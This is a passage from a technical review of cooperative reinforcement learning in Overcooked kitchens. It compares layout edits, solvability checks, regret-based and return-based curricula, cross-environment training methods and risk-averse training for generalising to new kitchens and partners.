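The check accepts all three kitchens but gives different lists for them:

| Kitchen | Left-hand cook can reach | Right-hand cook can reach | What must cross the divider for each soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Onions, dishes | Pots, hatch | Three onions and a dish |
| Dishes moved | Onions | Dishes, pots, hatch | Three onions |
| Gap opened | Everything | Everything | Nothing |

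#### Moving the dishes

After the dish dispenser moves, neither cook can make soup alone, but the left-hand cook no longer has to decide when to pass a dish instead of an onion. A pair that acts as it did before the move will fill both pots but serve nothing, because the left-hand cook looks for dishes where the dispenser used to be while the other cook waits for one to arrive.

Fewer handovers reduce the number of soups the right-hand cook can serve, because it has to fetch dishes itself from the new dispenser. On a simple routine, the cook takes 12 steps to move three onions from the divider to a pot. Plating a soup, serving it and returning takes another nine steps if the partner has left a dish beside the pots, but about 12 if the cook has to fetch one. The cook therefore spends about 24 steps on each soup instead of 21, and the number it could serve in 400 steps falls from about 19 to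 16.

#### Opening the gap

With the gap open, either cook can do every job, but passing onions across a counter is still a good plan. Passing takes four steps of each cook's time per onion, while carrying an onion through the gap and returning takes one cook eight steps, so a pair that keeps passing may lose nothing. But if the left-hand cook used to pass onions across the middle counter, where the gap is now, pressing "right" moves it into the gap instead of turning it to face the counter, and it blocks the only way through.

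Even with this change, a policy can't make soup with an idle partner from the standard start. The right-hand cook begins in the only cell beside the pots, and the left-hand cook begins in the only cell beside the dishes, so either one blocks the other by standing still. Of the seven floor cells, only the one at the top left keeps an idle partner out of the way. To test whether a policy can take over all the work, a tester has to start the partner there.

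The solvability check misses such problems because it assumes that the partner will always move aside. In a corridor one cell wide, two cooks cannot pass each other even if both cooperate. The tester can account for this by searching over pairs of cells, one for each cook, instead of single cells. The kitchen with the gap has only 42 such pairs. The most convincing proof that a kitchen is solvable is a run in which a planning program serves a soup.

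*ZSC-Eval* includes a similar permanent layout, Bothway Coordination, which gives both cooks access to onions and pots. The layout is meant to reduce the long waits in Forced Coordination and allow more ways of working together.

### When a lower return only means a harder kitchen

Each soup cooks for 20 steps, so one pot can produce at most 20 soups in 400 steps, for a return of 400. Two pots can produce at most 40 soups, so removing one halves the limit. The achievable number is lower because loading and emptying a pot also takes time. In Cramped Room, only one cook at a time can stand by the pot, so adding three onions and plating the soup takes at least four more steps per soup, which lowers the limit from 20 soups to 16.

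A halved ceiling does not explain a halved return by itself. The self-play pairs in *OvercookedV2* served about ten soups per episode in Forced Coordination, well below the limit for even one pot. To find out how much harder an edited kitchen is, the tester needs a reference score $J_{\text{ref}}$ in both the old kitchen and the new one. Dividing by it gives an adjusted retention:

$$\frac{J(\pi,\pi;\rho)\,/\,J_{\text{ref}}(\rho)}{J(\pi,\pi;\rho_0)\,/\,J_{\text{ref}}(\rho_0)} .$$

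Suppose a policy's return falls from 200 to 100. If the reference return falls from 220 to 110, the adjusted retention is 100%, and the whole loss is due to the harder kitchen. If the reference return falls only to 200, the adjusted retention is 55%, and most of the loss is due to the policy.

The reference score can come from a planning program or from a policy trained in the changed kitchen. A planner needs little enough computation to run on thousands of kitchens, and its score does not depend on a training seed. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) divide the number of soups served by an estimate of what one cook could serve alone. The estimate includes cooking time, interactions and the shortest paths between stations. A score of 1 matches a perfect lone cook, and a higher score means the team gained from having more cooks. In Cramped Room, for example, a lone cook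 can serve 10 soups, so a pair that serves 13 would score 1.3.

One of MEAL's experiments suggests that the estimate is about right. Single trained cooks scored 1.03 in its easiest kitchens and 0.97 in its medium ones. The 1.03 also shows that the estimated optimum is slightly too low in some kitchens. But a single-cook estimate is a poor measure of how hard it is to cooperate. Many of MEAL's hardest kitchens have separate rooms, where no cook could carry out the routine that the estimate assumes.

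A policy trained in the changed kitchen learns to cooperate there, so its score reflects the time lost to handovers and crowding. But training one for every kitchen takes a lot of compute. The policy's return is also only a lower bound on what a team can earn, so a poor training run makes the kitchen look harder than it is. A sensible compromise is to use a planner for all the kitchens and train reference policies for a few, including any that need handovers. If the two references give different estimates of how much harder a kitchen is, the tester should report both adjusted results.

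### Searching for kitchens where coordination fails

Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, built difficulty correction into an automatic search. They wanted kitchens where a simulated robot and a simulated person cooperated badly, but a search for low scores alone would mostly find kitchens with everything far apart. They therefore ran each kitchen twice. In one run, the robot's planner knew which job the person was doing. In the other, it had to infer the job from the person's movements. The search looked for the largest difference,

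$$\max_{\ell}\;\big[\,J(\text{informed robot}, \text{person};\ell) - J(\text{inferring robot}, \text{person};\ell)\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the layout and $J$ is a score for completing two soups quickly. Long distances lower both scores, so they largely cancel out.

A neural network trained on kitchens designed by people proposed new ones. Many were unusable, so an optimisation program made the smallest edit that gave each kitchen the right objects and let both cooks reach the important ones. This requirement guarantees the kitchen works but excludes kitchens like Forced Coordination. The search then grouped the kitchens by how the two cooks shared the work and kept the one with the largest difference in each group, which produced a variety of failures rather than many versions of the same one.

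Two of these kitchens exposed specific faults. In one, the person picked up an onion in the same step that the robot put the third onion into the pot. With no pot left to fill, the person went to stand by the full one and blocked the robot. In the other, the two met in a narrow corridor, and a rule for breaking deadlocks made the person step back at random. The robot inferred from this that the person wanted an onion, so it did not back up to let the person out.

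Like the planner's failures in the 2019 experiments, these failures come from wrong assumptions about the partner, not from unfamiliar states. They also depend on the partner being very predictable. Fontaine and colleagues replaced some of the person's actions with random ones and checked whether the kitchens still produced the same patterns of work and waiting. The rank correlations with the original measurements were between 0.39 and 0.76 with 10% random actions, and between 0.08 and 0.46 with 50%.

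Twenty-seven people then played with the robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. Kitchens chosen for uneven work produced larger differences between the person and the robot in how many onions each carried (p < .001) and how many soups each delivered (p = .01), though not in how many dishes. In kitchens chosen for smooth teamwork, the person and the robot spent more of the time moving simultaneously (p < .001), but time spent stuck did not differ significantly because people quickly gave way. A search with a simulated partner can therefore find deadlocks that rarely last when a person is playing.

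### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

The same kind of difference can guide training. A policy's regret in a kitchen is the best possible return there minus the policy's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi^*} J(\pi^*,\pi^*;\ell) - J(\pi,\pi;\ell).$$

A policy has high regret in a kitchen where it could do much better, so such kitchens seem good for training. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (latest version 2025) tests whether training on generated kitchens, chosen for high regret or at random, prepares agents for kitchens they have never seen.

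#### How the kitchens are made

The generator puts up to 15 walls on an empty grid, followed by the two cooks and one or two each of the hatches, onion dispensers, pots and dish dispensers. Four methods decide which kitchens the agents train in:

- **Domain randomisation** places everything at random.
- **Prioritised level replay (PLR)** also starts from random kitchens, but returns to those where it estimates that regret is high.
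- **ACCEL** edits the kitchens it replays by adding or removing walls and moving objects.
- **PAIRED** trains a second network to design kitchens. Two teams of agents play in each one, and the designer earns more when one team does much better than the other, which serves as an estimate of regret.

According to the *AMaze* page in the University of Stuttgart's code documentation, PAIRED's designer receives the unfinished kitchen, the step number and random noise each time it chooses a cell.

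The researchers trained each method with five seeds for about 400 million steps. They tested the agents in the five original layouts, which were kept out of training, and in 32 other kitchens made by transforming a simple square kitchen or generated at random. For comparison, they trained "oracle" agents directly on the five original layouts for 200 million steps.

#### Results in unfamiliar kitchens

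The researchers also compared three network designs. CNN-LSTM combines an image-processing network with a memory. CNN-S5 uses a different kind of memory. SoftMoE-LSTM adds a soft mixture-of-experts layer, in which four small networks each process learned blends of information from all over the kitchen. The mean self-play returns over the five original layouts were:

| Training kitchens | CNN-LSTM | SoftMoE-LSTM | CNN-S5 |
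|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| PLR | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ACCEL | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| PAIRED | 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| The five test layouts (oracle) | 204.4 | 216.8 | 166.6 |

PAIRED with the mixture-of-experts network performed significantly better than the other methods (p < .05), but it averaged less than one soup per episode and only 6% of the oracle's return. It served at least two soups in about 15% of episodes. The oracles show that all three networks can learn to play well in these kitchens, so neither the kitchens nor the networks' capacity explains the low scores.

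The paper's text says PAIRED succeeded in Asymmetric Advantages and Cramped Room, but its detailed results show scores of 33 in Asymmetric Advantages, 29 in Coordination Ring and only 9 in Cramped Room. The rows for Coordination Ring and Cramped Room may be swapped, because the oracle scored higher in Coordination Ring (293) than in Cramped Room (202), while the self-play agents in *OvercookedV2* did better in Cramped Room. Either way, PAIRED earned almost nothing in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

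The transformed kitchens are the smallest of the layout changes. The researchers grouped kitchens that have the same best strategy apart from mirroring and rotation, so a policy that had learned the strategy should score the same throughout a group, but returns varied widely within groups. Between groups, PAIRED's mean return fell from 31.5 in medium-sized kitchens to 4.7 in one set of narrow ones. This fall is harder to interpret, because no oracle trained in the transformed kitchens and the narrow ones may allow fewer soups. However, domain randomisation's mean fell only from 13.1 to 11.3 between the same two groups, which suggests that the difficulty of the narrow kitchens does not fully explain PAIRED's fall.

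#### Results with unfamiliar partners

Each of the five original layouts also has two sets of 24 test partners. One comes from FCP and the other from MEP, and both include weak, middling and strong copies. These partners trained in the layout where the test takes place, so they know the kitchen while the tested agent does not. With the FCP partners, the mean returns were:

| Tested agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Coordination Ring |
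|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7 | 9 | 66 | 2 | 20 |
| PAIRED with SoftMoE | 46 | 12 | 72 | 2 | 24 |
| Oracle | 126 | 23 | 121 | 22 | 60 |

PAIRED scores 72 points in Cramped Room, but an agent acting at random gets 66 because a skilled partner does most of the cooking. PAIRED clearly beats random actions only in Asymmetric Advantages. Tests with a partner therefore need a random agent as a control as much as they need an oracle. The oracle's low score in Counter Circuit shows that knowing a kitchen does not ensure good play with a new partner.

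#### The objection that many kitchens are impossible

The generator does not check whether players can make soup in the kitchens it creates. The researchers found that about a quarter of the random kitchens were unsolvable and that many others required long, inefficient routes. A critic could fairly say that the training methods failed because so many of the training kitchens were poor.

The paper responds that earlier work on generated environments did not check solvability either, and that the curriculum method is responsible for choosing good kitchens. The second point has some logic, because even the best team earns nothing in an impossible kitchen, so regret is zero and a method that seeks high regret should avoid it. In practice, none of the four methods could guarantee solvable kitchens, even late in training.

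Impossible kitchens alone are unlikely to explain such low scores. If a quarter of the training under domain randomisation was wasted, about 300 million steps in solvable kitchens remained. A more plausible explanation is that those kitchens required too little cooperation. The researchers found that the training kitchens tended to become open and simple, while the agents did worst in test kitchens with narrow corridors or widely spaced objects. Running the same methods with a solvability check would show how much the impossible kitchens mattered.

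### Choosing practice kitchens by return instead of regret

For *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Won-Sang You, Tae-Gwan Ha and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 different kitchens, each seven cells by five. Their program removed objects that nobody could reach and used a path-finding algorithm to test whether the cooks could reach the rest.

Their method sends the agent to practise wherever it has recently done worst:

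1. Choose a partner from a pool of earlier copies of the agent, favouring the one with the lowest return in any kitchen on its record.
2. Either replay one of that partner's low-return kitchens or try a new one.
3. Record the return, and update the agent only if the kitchen was a replay.
4. From time to time, add a frozen copy of the agent to the pool.

The researchers compared the return-based method with domain randomisation, PLR and MAESTRO, a method developed for competitive games that uses regret to choose partners and kitchens. They tested all four in five unseen kitchens, using three seeds and a human proxy with settings fitted to human play. The return-based method did best in every kitchen. Replacing regret with return also improved PLR. In a test with 20 people, the return-based method did best in every kitchen except the hardest.

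The researchers conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation, but the experiment supports only a narrower claim about how regret was estimated. Nobody knows the best possible return in each kitchen, so PLR and MAESTRO estimated regret from how far the agent's results exceeded its own predictions. If a team serves no soup and its network predicts a return of zero, this estimate is zero, however many soups a better team could serve. The agent is then least likely to revisit the kitchens where cooperation has failed completely. PAIRED's estimate, which compares two teams, avoids this problem as long as one of the teams succeeds. That may help explain why PAIRED did best in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, while PLR, with another estimate based on the agent's own results, did worse than training on random kitchens.

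Low return has the opposite weakness, because it can mean either that the team plays badly or that no team could do well in that kitchen. Without a solvability check, the method would keep choosing impossible kitchens. The researchers acknowledge that even with the check, it can choose kitchens and partners that are too hard to learn from.

### Learning one kitchen after another

MEAL uses generated kitchens to study continual learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks without going back to earlier ones. Two of its authors also worked on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, but MEAL's generator accepts a kitchen only if the cooks can make and deliver at least one soup. The kitchens come in three levels:

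| Level | Width and height | Share of obstacles | Typical demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–7 cells | About 15% | One cook can often do everything |
| 2 | 8–9 cells | About 25% | Cooks must avoid blocking narrow passages |
| 3 | 10–11 cells | About 35% | Rooms are often separate, so cooks must hand things over |

Agents trained for 100 million steps in each kitchen before moving to the next. Without protection against forgetting, they averaged only 0.05 across all the Level 1 kitchens at the end of training, where a score of 1 matches a perfect cook working alone. PackNet, a method that reserves part of the network for each kitchen, scored 1.75 on Level 1 and 1.29 on Level 3. One network can therefore store good cooperative routines for many kitchens.

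The number of kitchens in the series can change which methods score well. EWC, which discourages changes to the connections that mattered for earlier kitchens, scored 1.60 after ten kitchens but 0.23 after 100. A version that gradually relaxes the oldest restrictions scored 1.55 after ten kitchens and 1.45 after 100.

It is less clear whether earlier kitchens help an agent learn the next one. Tomilin and colleagues compare each learning curve with that of an agent starting from scratch, and most methods get negative transfer scores. PackNet's is −0.05 on Level 1, even though they also report that PackNet served more soups during training than agents starting from scratch. The published formula could be responsible, because it divides by one minus the average score of the agent starting from scratch. When that average is above 1, as it can be for a good pair, the divisor is negative and an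 improvement counts as a loss.

The agents trained in every kitchen where they were tested, so none of these scores measures play in a held-out layout. They also had access to the kitchen's identity, and the network had a separate output layer for each kitchen. With a single shared output layer, three methods scored about a third as much. A new kitchen would have no output layer, so a tester would have to reuse one from an old kitchen or use the lower-scoring shared layer.

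## Testing a new kitchen and a new partner together

A policy can learn to adjust to its partner and still depend on the environment it was trained in. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* shows this in a game much simpler than Overcooked, then tests whether training in many kitchens removes the dependence.

### The Dual Destination game

Two agents start on opposite sides of an open five-by-five grid that contains two green goal cells. At each step, each agent moves one cell or stays still. The agents lose 1 point at every step and earn 3 points for each step in which they stand on different goals. In the fixed version of the game, both goals are equally far from both agents, so two conventions work equally well. The red agent can take the upper goal and the blue agent the lower one, or the reverse.

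Self-play settles on one of these conventions, so two separately trained agents may both head for the same goal. FCP does better because the learner trains with partners of both kinds and can learn to take whichever goal the partner leaves. But the goals never move during training, so "go down if the partner goes up" gets the same reward as "go to the free goal". An agent that has learned the first rule adapts to its partner but fails when the goals are in new places.

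The researchers' alternative, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), uses ordinary self-play but puts the agents and goals in new random cells every episode. The researchers kept the fixed version out of this training, so it was new to the CEC agents but familiar to the others.

An ideal pair in the fixed version spends three steps walking, at a cost of 1 point each, and then gains 3 − 1 = 2 points in each of the remaining 97 steps. Dividing by 200, the total for a pair that gained 2 points in all 100 steps, gives

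$$\frac{97 \times 2 - 3}{200} = 0.955 .$$

Separately trained CEC agents averaged 0.931 together, with a standard error of 0.013. The shortfall of 0.024 is 4.8 points per episode. A pair loses 3 points for each step of delay and 100 points if it never reaches different goals. The same average could therefore result from every pair arriving about a step and a half late, or from one episode in 60 failing completely and the rest being perfect.

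CEC agents averaged 0.966 in 100 new arrangements, higher than 0.955 because random placement can put agents closer to the goals. CEC beat both self-play and FCP in the fixed version and in the new arrangements (p < .001). FCP agents coped with new partners in the fixed version but failed when the goals moved.

A harder version adds two pink goals. The agents score if they stand on the two green goals or on the two pink ones, which makes four conventions instead of two. The mean scores with new partners were:

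| Training | Fixed version | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| CEC | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Population training | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play | 0.083 | 0.004 |

CEC still did best, even in the fixed version, which only the other two methods had trained on. But its scores were less than half of those in the simpler game. Moving the goals prevents agents from tying a convention to particular cells, though they can still learn to always choose green. That convention works in every arrangement but fails with a partner that always chooses pink. The harder game may also take longer to learn, which would lower the scores even between agents with the same convention.

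### Cross-environment cooperation in Overcooked

Population training averages the return over many partners in one kitchen. CEC keeps the agent's own copy as its partner and averages over many kitchens instead. If $\mathcal{M}$ is a distribution over kitchens and $\rho_m$ the distribution of starting states in kitchen $m$, its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J(\pi,\pi;\rho_m)\big].$$

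Neither method includes the situation in the combined test, $J(\pi_i,\pi_j;\rho_m)$, where both the partner and the kitchen are new.

CEC could still help with new partners because some conventions stop working when the kitchen changes. "Walk clockwise" is useless in a kitchen without a loop, whereas "bring an onion to a pot that needs one" works everywhere. The agent's training partner, a copy of itself, also has to behave differently in different kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes CEC as a way to make training partners more diverse by changing the layout.

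#### How the generator works

Each training kitchen comes from six steps:

1. Choose one of the five original layouts at random and keep only its walls and floor.
2. Put an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot and a hatch on random counters that a cook can reach.
3. Put a second set of these objects on other counters.
4. Place the cooks on random floor cells, with one in each room if the kitchen has two rooms.
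5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half of the time, and surround it with extra walls to fill a grid of nine cells by nine.
6. Discard the kitchen if its objects are in the same places as those of a test kitchen.

The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens, but each has one of five floor plans, taken from the five original layouts. CEC trained on these floor plans but never with the original arrangement of objects, so the original layouts count as held-out. The 100 new test kitchens also come from this generator. The test is therefore easier than the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, which places the walls at random, and scores from the two are not comparable.

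The researchers describe the kitchens as solvable, but the published steps do not quite guarantee it. In a kitchen with the walls of Forced Coordination, two dish dispensers and a hatch could occupy all three dividing counters. If both onion dispensers were on the left and both pots on the right, no onion could reach a pot. Such kitchens should be uncommon, but any that appeared in a test would lower every method's average.

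#### Scores in familiar and new kitchens

The researchers compared CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T, a self-play method designed for new partners. In E3T, the partner is a copy of the agent that acts at random about half of the time, so the agent has to learn to handle unexpected actions. A second network predicts the partner's next action, which the agent uses to choose its own. The researchers trained self-play, FCP and E3T separately in each of the five original kitchens. Every method had six seeds and three billion training steps, which takes about five hours on one graphics processor at the speed the researchers report.

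In cross-play on the five original layouts, CEC agents had a mean return of 130.51, or about six and a half soups. This was more than any of the three single-kitchen methods earned. It is the study's most persuasive result, because every method could cook in these kitchens and only CEC had not trained in them. In the 100 new kitchens, CEC again did best by a wide margin (p < .0001), while FCP and E3T earned nothing in any of them.

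The researchers also trained copies of the CEC agents for another 100 million steps of self-play, each in one of the original kitchens. This raised their cross-play return in that kitchen but reduced it to 41.73 in the new kitchens, well below the return of the agents without extra training. The extra steps added only about 3% to the training, but the agents lost much of their ability to generalize. A tester who receives a policy "pre-trained on many kitchens" therefore needs to know what training followed the pre-training.

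High cross-play scores could mean that every CEC seed had learned the same convention, so the researchers also paired agents from different methods. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent learned to go round clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together, but a CEC agent could work with either. Averaged over the original layouts, CEC agents worked with other methods' agents about as well as the population-trained agents did.

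They then treated the choice of method as a game in which a population of players gradually switches to whichever method scores higher with the methods the others are using. In both sets of kitchens, the population shifted towards CEC or its fine-tuned version. This is useful evidence that CEC's success in the original layouts does not depend on meeting other CEC agents. The result adds little for the new kitchens, because any method that can serve a soup will displace methods that score zero.

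### What a score of zero can show

The researchers conclude from the zeros that single-kitchen methods cannot generalise to new cooperative settings. The scores show that these agents are useless in the new kitchens, but not that they cooperate badly. An agent that has learned to "move to the third cell from the left and interact" may never get an onion into a pot, whoever its partner is. The zeros also cannot be used to rank FCP and E3T, because one method may have produced much better partners that still scored zero because they could not work in the new kitchens.

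A floor at zero also distorts the two-by-two comparison. Suppose a policy earns 200 in its familiar kitchen with its own copy and 150 there with a new partner, but nothing in a new kitchen with either. The interaction is then

$$I = 0 - 150 - 0 + 200 = 50 .$$

A positive interaction means that a new partner lowers the return less in a new kitchen than in a familiar one. In this example, that happens only because the return could not fall any further.

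Four further runs would help to separate an inability to cook from an inability to cooperate:

| Run in the new kitchen | If the policy cannot cook there | If it can cook, but not with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the policy with its own copy | The return is near zero | The return is well above zero |
| Make the partner stand out of the way | The policy serves nothing | The policy serves soup, provided one cook can do every job |
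| Pair it with partners trained in that kitchen | It adds no more than an agent that acts at random | It does well with some partners and badly with others |
| Count the onions put in pots and the dishes fetched | Both counts are low with every partner | Both are higher with its own copy than with a stranger |

The run with the policy's own copy should come first because it takes the least work and can make the other runs unnecessary. If the policy earns no reward with its own copy, cross-play in that kitchen cannot measure how well it handles unfamiliar partners. The tester can then try milder changes, such as moving one dispenser, until the policy earns some reward with its own copy. The SP–XP gap is then informative again.

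### How many kitchens an agent needs

An earlier experiment compared several training-set sizes between one kitchen and billions. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained agents in sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated kitchens, with ten training runs for each size. They tested all the agents in the same 100 held-out kitchens. Their generator varied the walls as well as the objects. It made kitchens four to nine cells on each side, scattered counters inside, placed one to three of each object and checked that the players could make and deliver soup.

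Returns in the held-out kitchens rose with the number of training kitchens. The difference between returns in training and held-out kitchens was already much smaller with ten training kitchens than with one, and it was close to zero with about 1,000 (F(4,45) = 106.8, p < .001). Part of the reduction came from slightly lower returns in the training kitchens. A small difference does not by itself show that a policy is good, because an agent that earned nothing in any kitchen would have no difference.

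McKee and colleagues also paired agents that had trained in different numbers of kitchens. In held-out kitchens, a team did better if either agent had trained more widely, and best if both had. In a kitchen where both had trained, two agents that knew only that kitchen worked together fairly well, but a team generally did worse when just one of them knew only that kitchen. Knowing a kitchen thoroughly is therefore not enough when the partner has learned to cook differently. The best teams there had trained in 100 or 1,000 kitchens, not 10,000.

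A separate experiment, in a single kitchen, varied the number of agents that learned together from one to eight. Diversity here means the chance that two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same state. Larger populations were more diverse and produced agents that earned more in cross-play (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = .008). Most of the gain came from increasing the population from one agent to two.

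McKee and colleagues showed that both kinds of variety can help in Overcooked, but not which helps more. Their kitchen experiment used one agent per population, and their population experiment trained and tested agents in a single kitchen. The results therefore don't show whether a varied population still helps an agent that has already trained in thousands of kitchens. The answer may also depend on the game, since larger populations made no significant difference in two of the other three games they tested, one about harvesting apples and one about avoiding traffic collisions.

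### Varying partners and kitchens together

A first attempt to vary partners and kitchens in the same training run went badly. The CEC researchers trained E3T, with its half-random partner, in generated kitchens. The agents averaged a return of only 28.21 on the original layouts, compared with 130.51 for plain CEC. In the 100 new kitchens, they averaged 58.13, slightly more than the fine-tuned agents. The researchers suggest that the random partner made learning noisier and that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

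Zhang and colleagues combined the two more successfully in cross-environment co-play (CECP), which runs both stages of FCP across generated kitchens. Several partners first learn in self-play, as in CEC. A new agent, the cooperator, then trains with frozen copies of six of them, saved early, midway and late in their training, for a total of 18 policies.

The cooperator also has to predict the next state of the kitchen. Its network condenses everything it has seen in the episode into a list of numbers, and from these numbers and its own chosen action, it predicts what the kitchen will look like one step later. The full objective is

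$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\ \pi' \sim \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}}\big[J(\pi,\pi';\rho_m)\big] - \lambda L_{\text{pred}},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the population trained across kitchens, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. In a game with fixed rules, the main thing the cooperator does not know about the next step is what its partner will do. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, a correct prediction has to include the extra onion. Predicting the kitchen therefore pushes the network to keep track of the partner.

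#### The foraging task

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a small foraging game that reverses the rule of Dual Destination. The game again has two goals on a grid, but the agents earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. They tested both familiar and new partners with both familiar and new goal positions, which gives the complete two-by-two comparison that the CEC study lacked.

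All methods did well when the partner and the goals were both familiar. Self-play and FCP failed whenever the goals were in new places, even with a familiar partner. This loss clearly comes from the changed environment, which supports the suspicion that the zeros in Overcooked do too. CEC agents handled new goals well with a familiar partner but earned less with a new partner. When the partner and the goal positions were both new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents.

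If each CEC agent had its own fixed rule for choosing a goal, we would expect scores to fall by about half. Two agents that had not trained together would choose the same goal about half the time, and neither would give way when they chose different ones. The scores alone do not prove this explanation, but they show that agents can still rely on conventions after training in varied environments.

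The same is true in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues compared how partners in CECP's population, all trained across the same distribution of kitchens, acted in identical situations. When holding an onion and facing up in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some partners preferred to go up and start a clockwise loop, while others preferred to go right and start an anticlockwise one.

#### Cross-play in Overcooked

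The Overcooked comparison included self-play, FCP, MEP, CEC, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi, like MEP, encourages variety among the training partners, and PACE rewards the agent for identifying its partner. In cross-play on the five original layouts, where every method except CEC and CECP had trained, CECP had a significantly higher mean return than all six. In the 100 new kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed and CECP again beat CEC. CECP also scored highest with human proxies, and later with people.

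The proxy result matters because cross-play may overstate how well CECP works with new partners. The training description suggests a pool of eight partners, with six used for practice and two kept for testing. If every cooperator drew its six from the same eight, any two cooperators shared at least four partners and could have picked up the same habits from them. The human proxies came from recorded games, so shared training partners cannot explain CECP's advantage with them.

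CECP's population was not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each population disagreed about what to do in the same state, with 0 meaning complete agreement. The averages over the five layouts were 0.299 for CECP, 0.309 for FCP, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. Each population was scored on states from its own games, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign in these figures that CECP succeeded because its partners were more varied. Its advantage seems to come from where the partners and the cooperator practised.

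Removing the next-state prediction also clearly lowered CECP's cross-play return throughout training. In full CECP agents, the network's internal activations indicated whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and did so more clearly as an episode went on. The same analysis of a CEC agent found no such improvement.

The cooperator also used this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion while the upper pot contained two onions and the nearer, right-hand pot contained one. With a well-trained partner, it usually put its onion in the nearer pot, presumably because it could rely on the partner to bring the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. Across all five layouts, the partner's stage of training significantly affected the cooperator's actions in otherwise identical states (p < .001).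 Zhang and colleagues caution that the network captures the partner's general skill better than its specific intentions, and a convention such as the direction of travel depends on intentions.

CECP trained six partners and a cooperator for three billion steps each, a total of 21 billion and seven times as many as one CEC agent. The original CEC agents were still improving when their training stopped, so longer training might have closed part of the gap with CECP. The reported comparisons also leave out a CEC agent with next-state prediction but no partner population, so it is hard to tell how much of CECP's advantage over CEC comes from the partners and how much from the prediction.

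### Preparing for a partner that does less

A researcher can train an agent to expect its current partner to let it down, instead of collecting more partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to prevent free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to the other. A free-rider can earn an excellent self-play return because its training partner has learned to do all the work.

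Their smallest example has two players who each choose to work or stay idle. Both receive 1 point if at least one of them works, but each player who works loses 0.4 points. A worker therefore always ends up with 0.6, while an idler gets 1 if the partner works and 0 if not. If the partner works with probability $q$, idling is better whenever $q > 0.6$. A player that expects its partner to work will stay idle, so two such players from different training runs both score 0 when paired. Allowing for a partner that works less often leads a player to work instead.

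Strategic risk aversion builds this caution into the objective. An agent with policy $\pi$ and partner $\pi'$ maximises

$$\min_{p}\Big[\,U(\pi,p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi')\Big],$$

where $U$ is the agent's expected reward after its own costs, $p$ is an imagined partner that tries to do harm, and KL measures how far $p$ departs from the real partner. The number $\tau$ controls the caution. When it is small, departures are expensive and the imagined partner stays close to the real one. When it is large, the agent prepares for much worse behaviour. The penalty is meant to keep the imagined partner from simply blocking the hatch. The risk-sensitive agents of Gonzales and colleagues rest on the same idea.

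Qu and colleagues prove that risk aversion limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games with a shared reward and private costs. If the level of risk aversion $\tau$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game, the two players' costs differ by at most $\delta$ in any equilibrium. Halving this limit therefore takes four times as much risk aversion.

Their training algorithm, SRPO, gives each agent an adversary network that plays the partner's role during training. They compared it with ordinary PPO in a five-by-five grid based on Overcooked, where agents carry onions to a pot but don't handle dishes or serve soup. Picking up an onion earns the team 1 point and delivering it earns 10, but each agent loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. They trained each method 30 times to produce a full table of cross-play scores.

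PPO always produced one free-rider and one worker. These pairs did well in training, but pairing agents from different runs sometimes put two free-riders together, and their scores collapsed. With SRPO, both agents contributed, the training return was higher than with PPO, and returns hardly changed with a new partner. As the researchers raised $\tau$, free-riding disappeared. Making the agents' actions more random, which had helped with new partners in the card game Hanabi, did not solve the problem here.

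This grid is a poor guide to standard Overcooked because moving in Overcooked carries no penalty, so an idle cook gains nothing by resting. Free-riding can still arise for other reasons, as when Carroll and colleagues' agents let a competent clone do the work, but it is much more attractive when each agent is penalized for its own moves.

The held-out test whose results the paper describes uses a different game, Tag, in which two chasers try to catch a runner. The chasers trained against one runner, then played with a new partner against a new runner. PPO's chasers did slightly better than SRPO's in training but much worse after these changes, which barely affected SRPO's returns. The PPO agents began with high returns, so a floor effect does not explain their drop.

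This result does not show that SRPO can handle a new kitchen, because a new runner changes another agent's behavior but not the arena. Testing this would require training SRPO agents across generated kitchens and comparing them with CEC agents trained for the same number of steps. If SRPO were trained in only one kitchen, it would probably score as low as FCP and E3T, too low to tell whether its caution had helped.

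## Finding the cause of a drop: unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

When a policy earns much less with a new partner than with its own copy, the score does not reveal why. Practice from more varied starting states might repair one policy and do nothing for another with the same return. *OvercookedV2* distinguishes three causes of an SP–XP gap:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | Likely remedy |
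|---|---|---|---|
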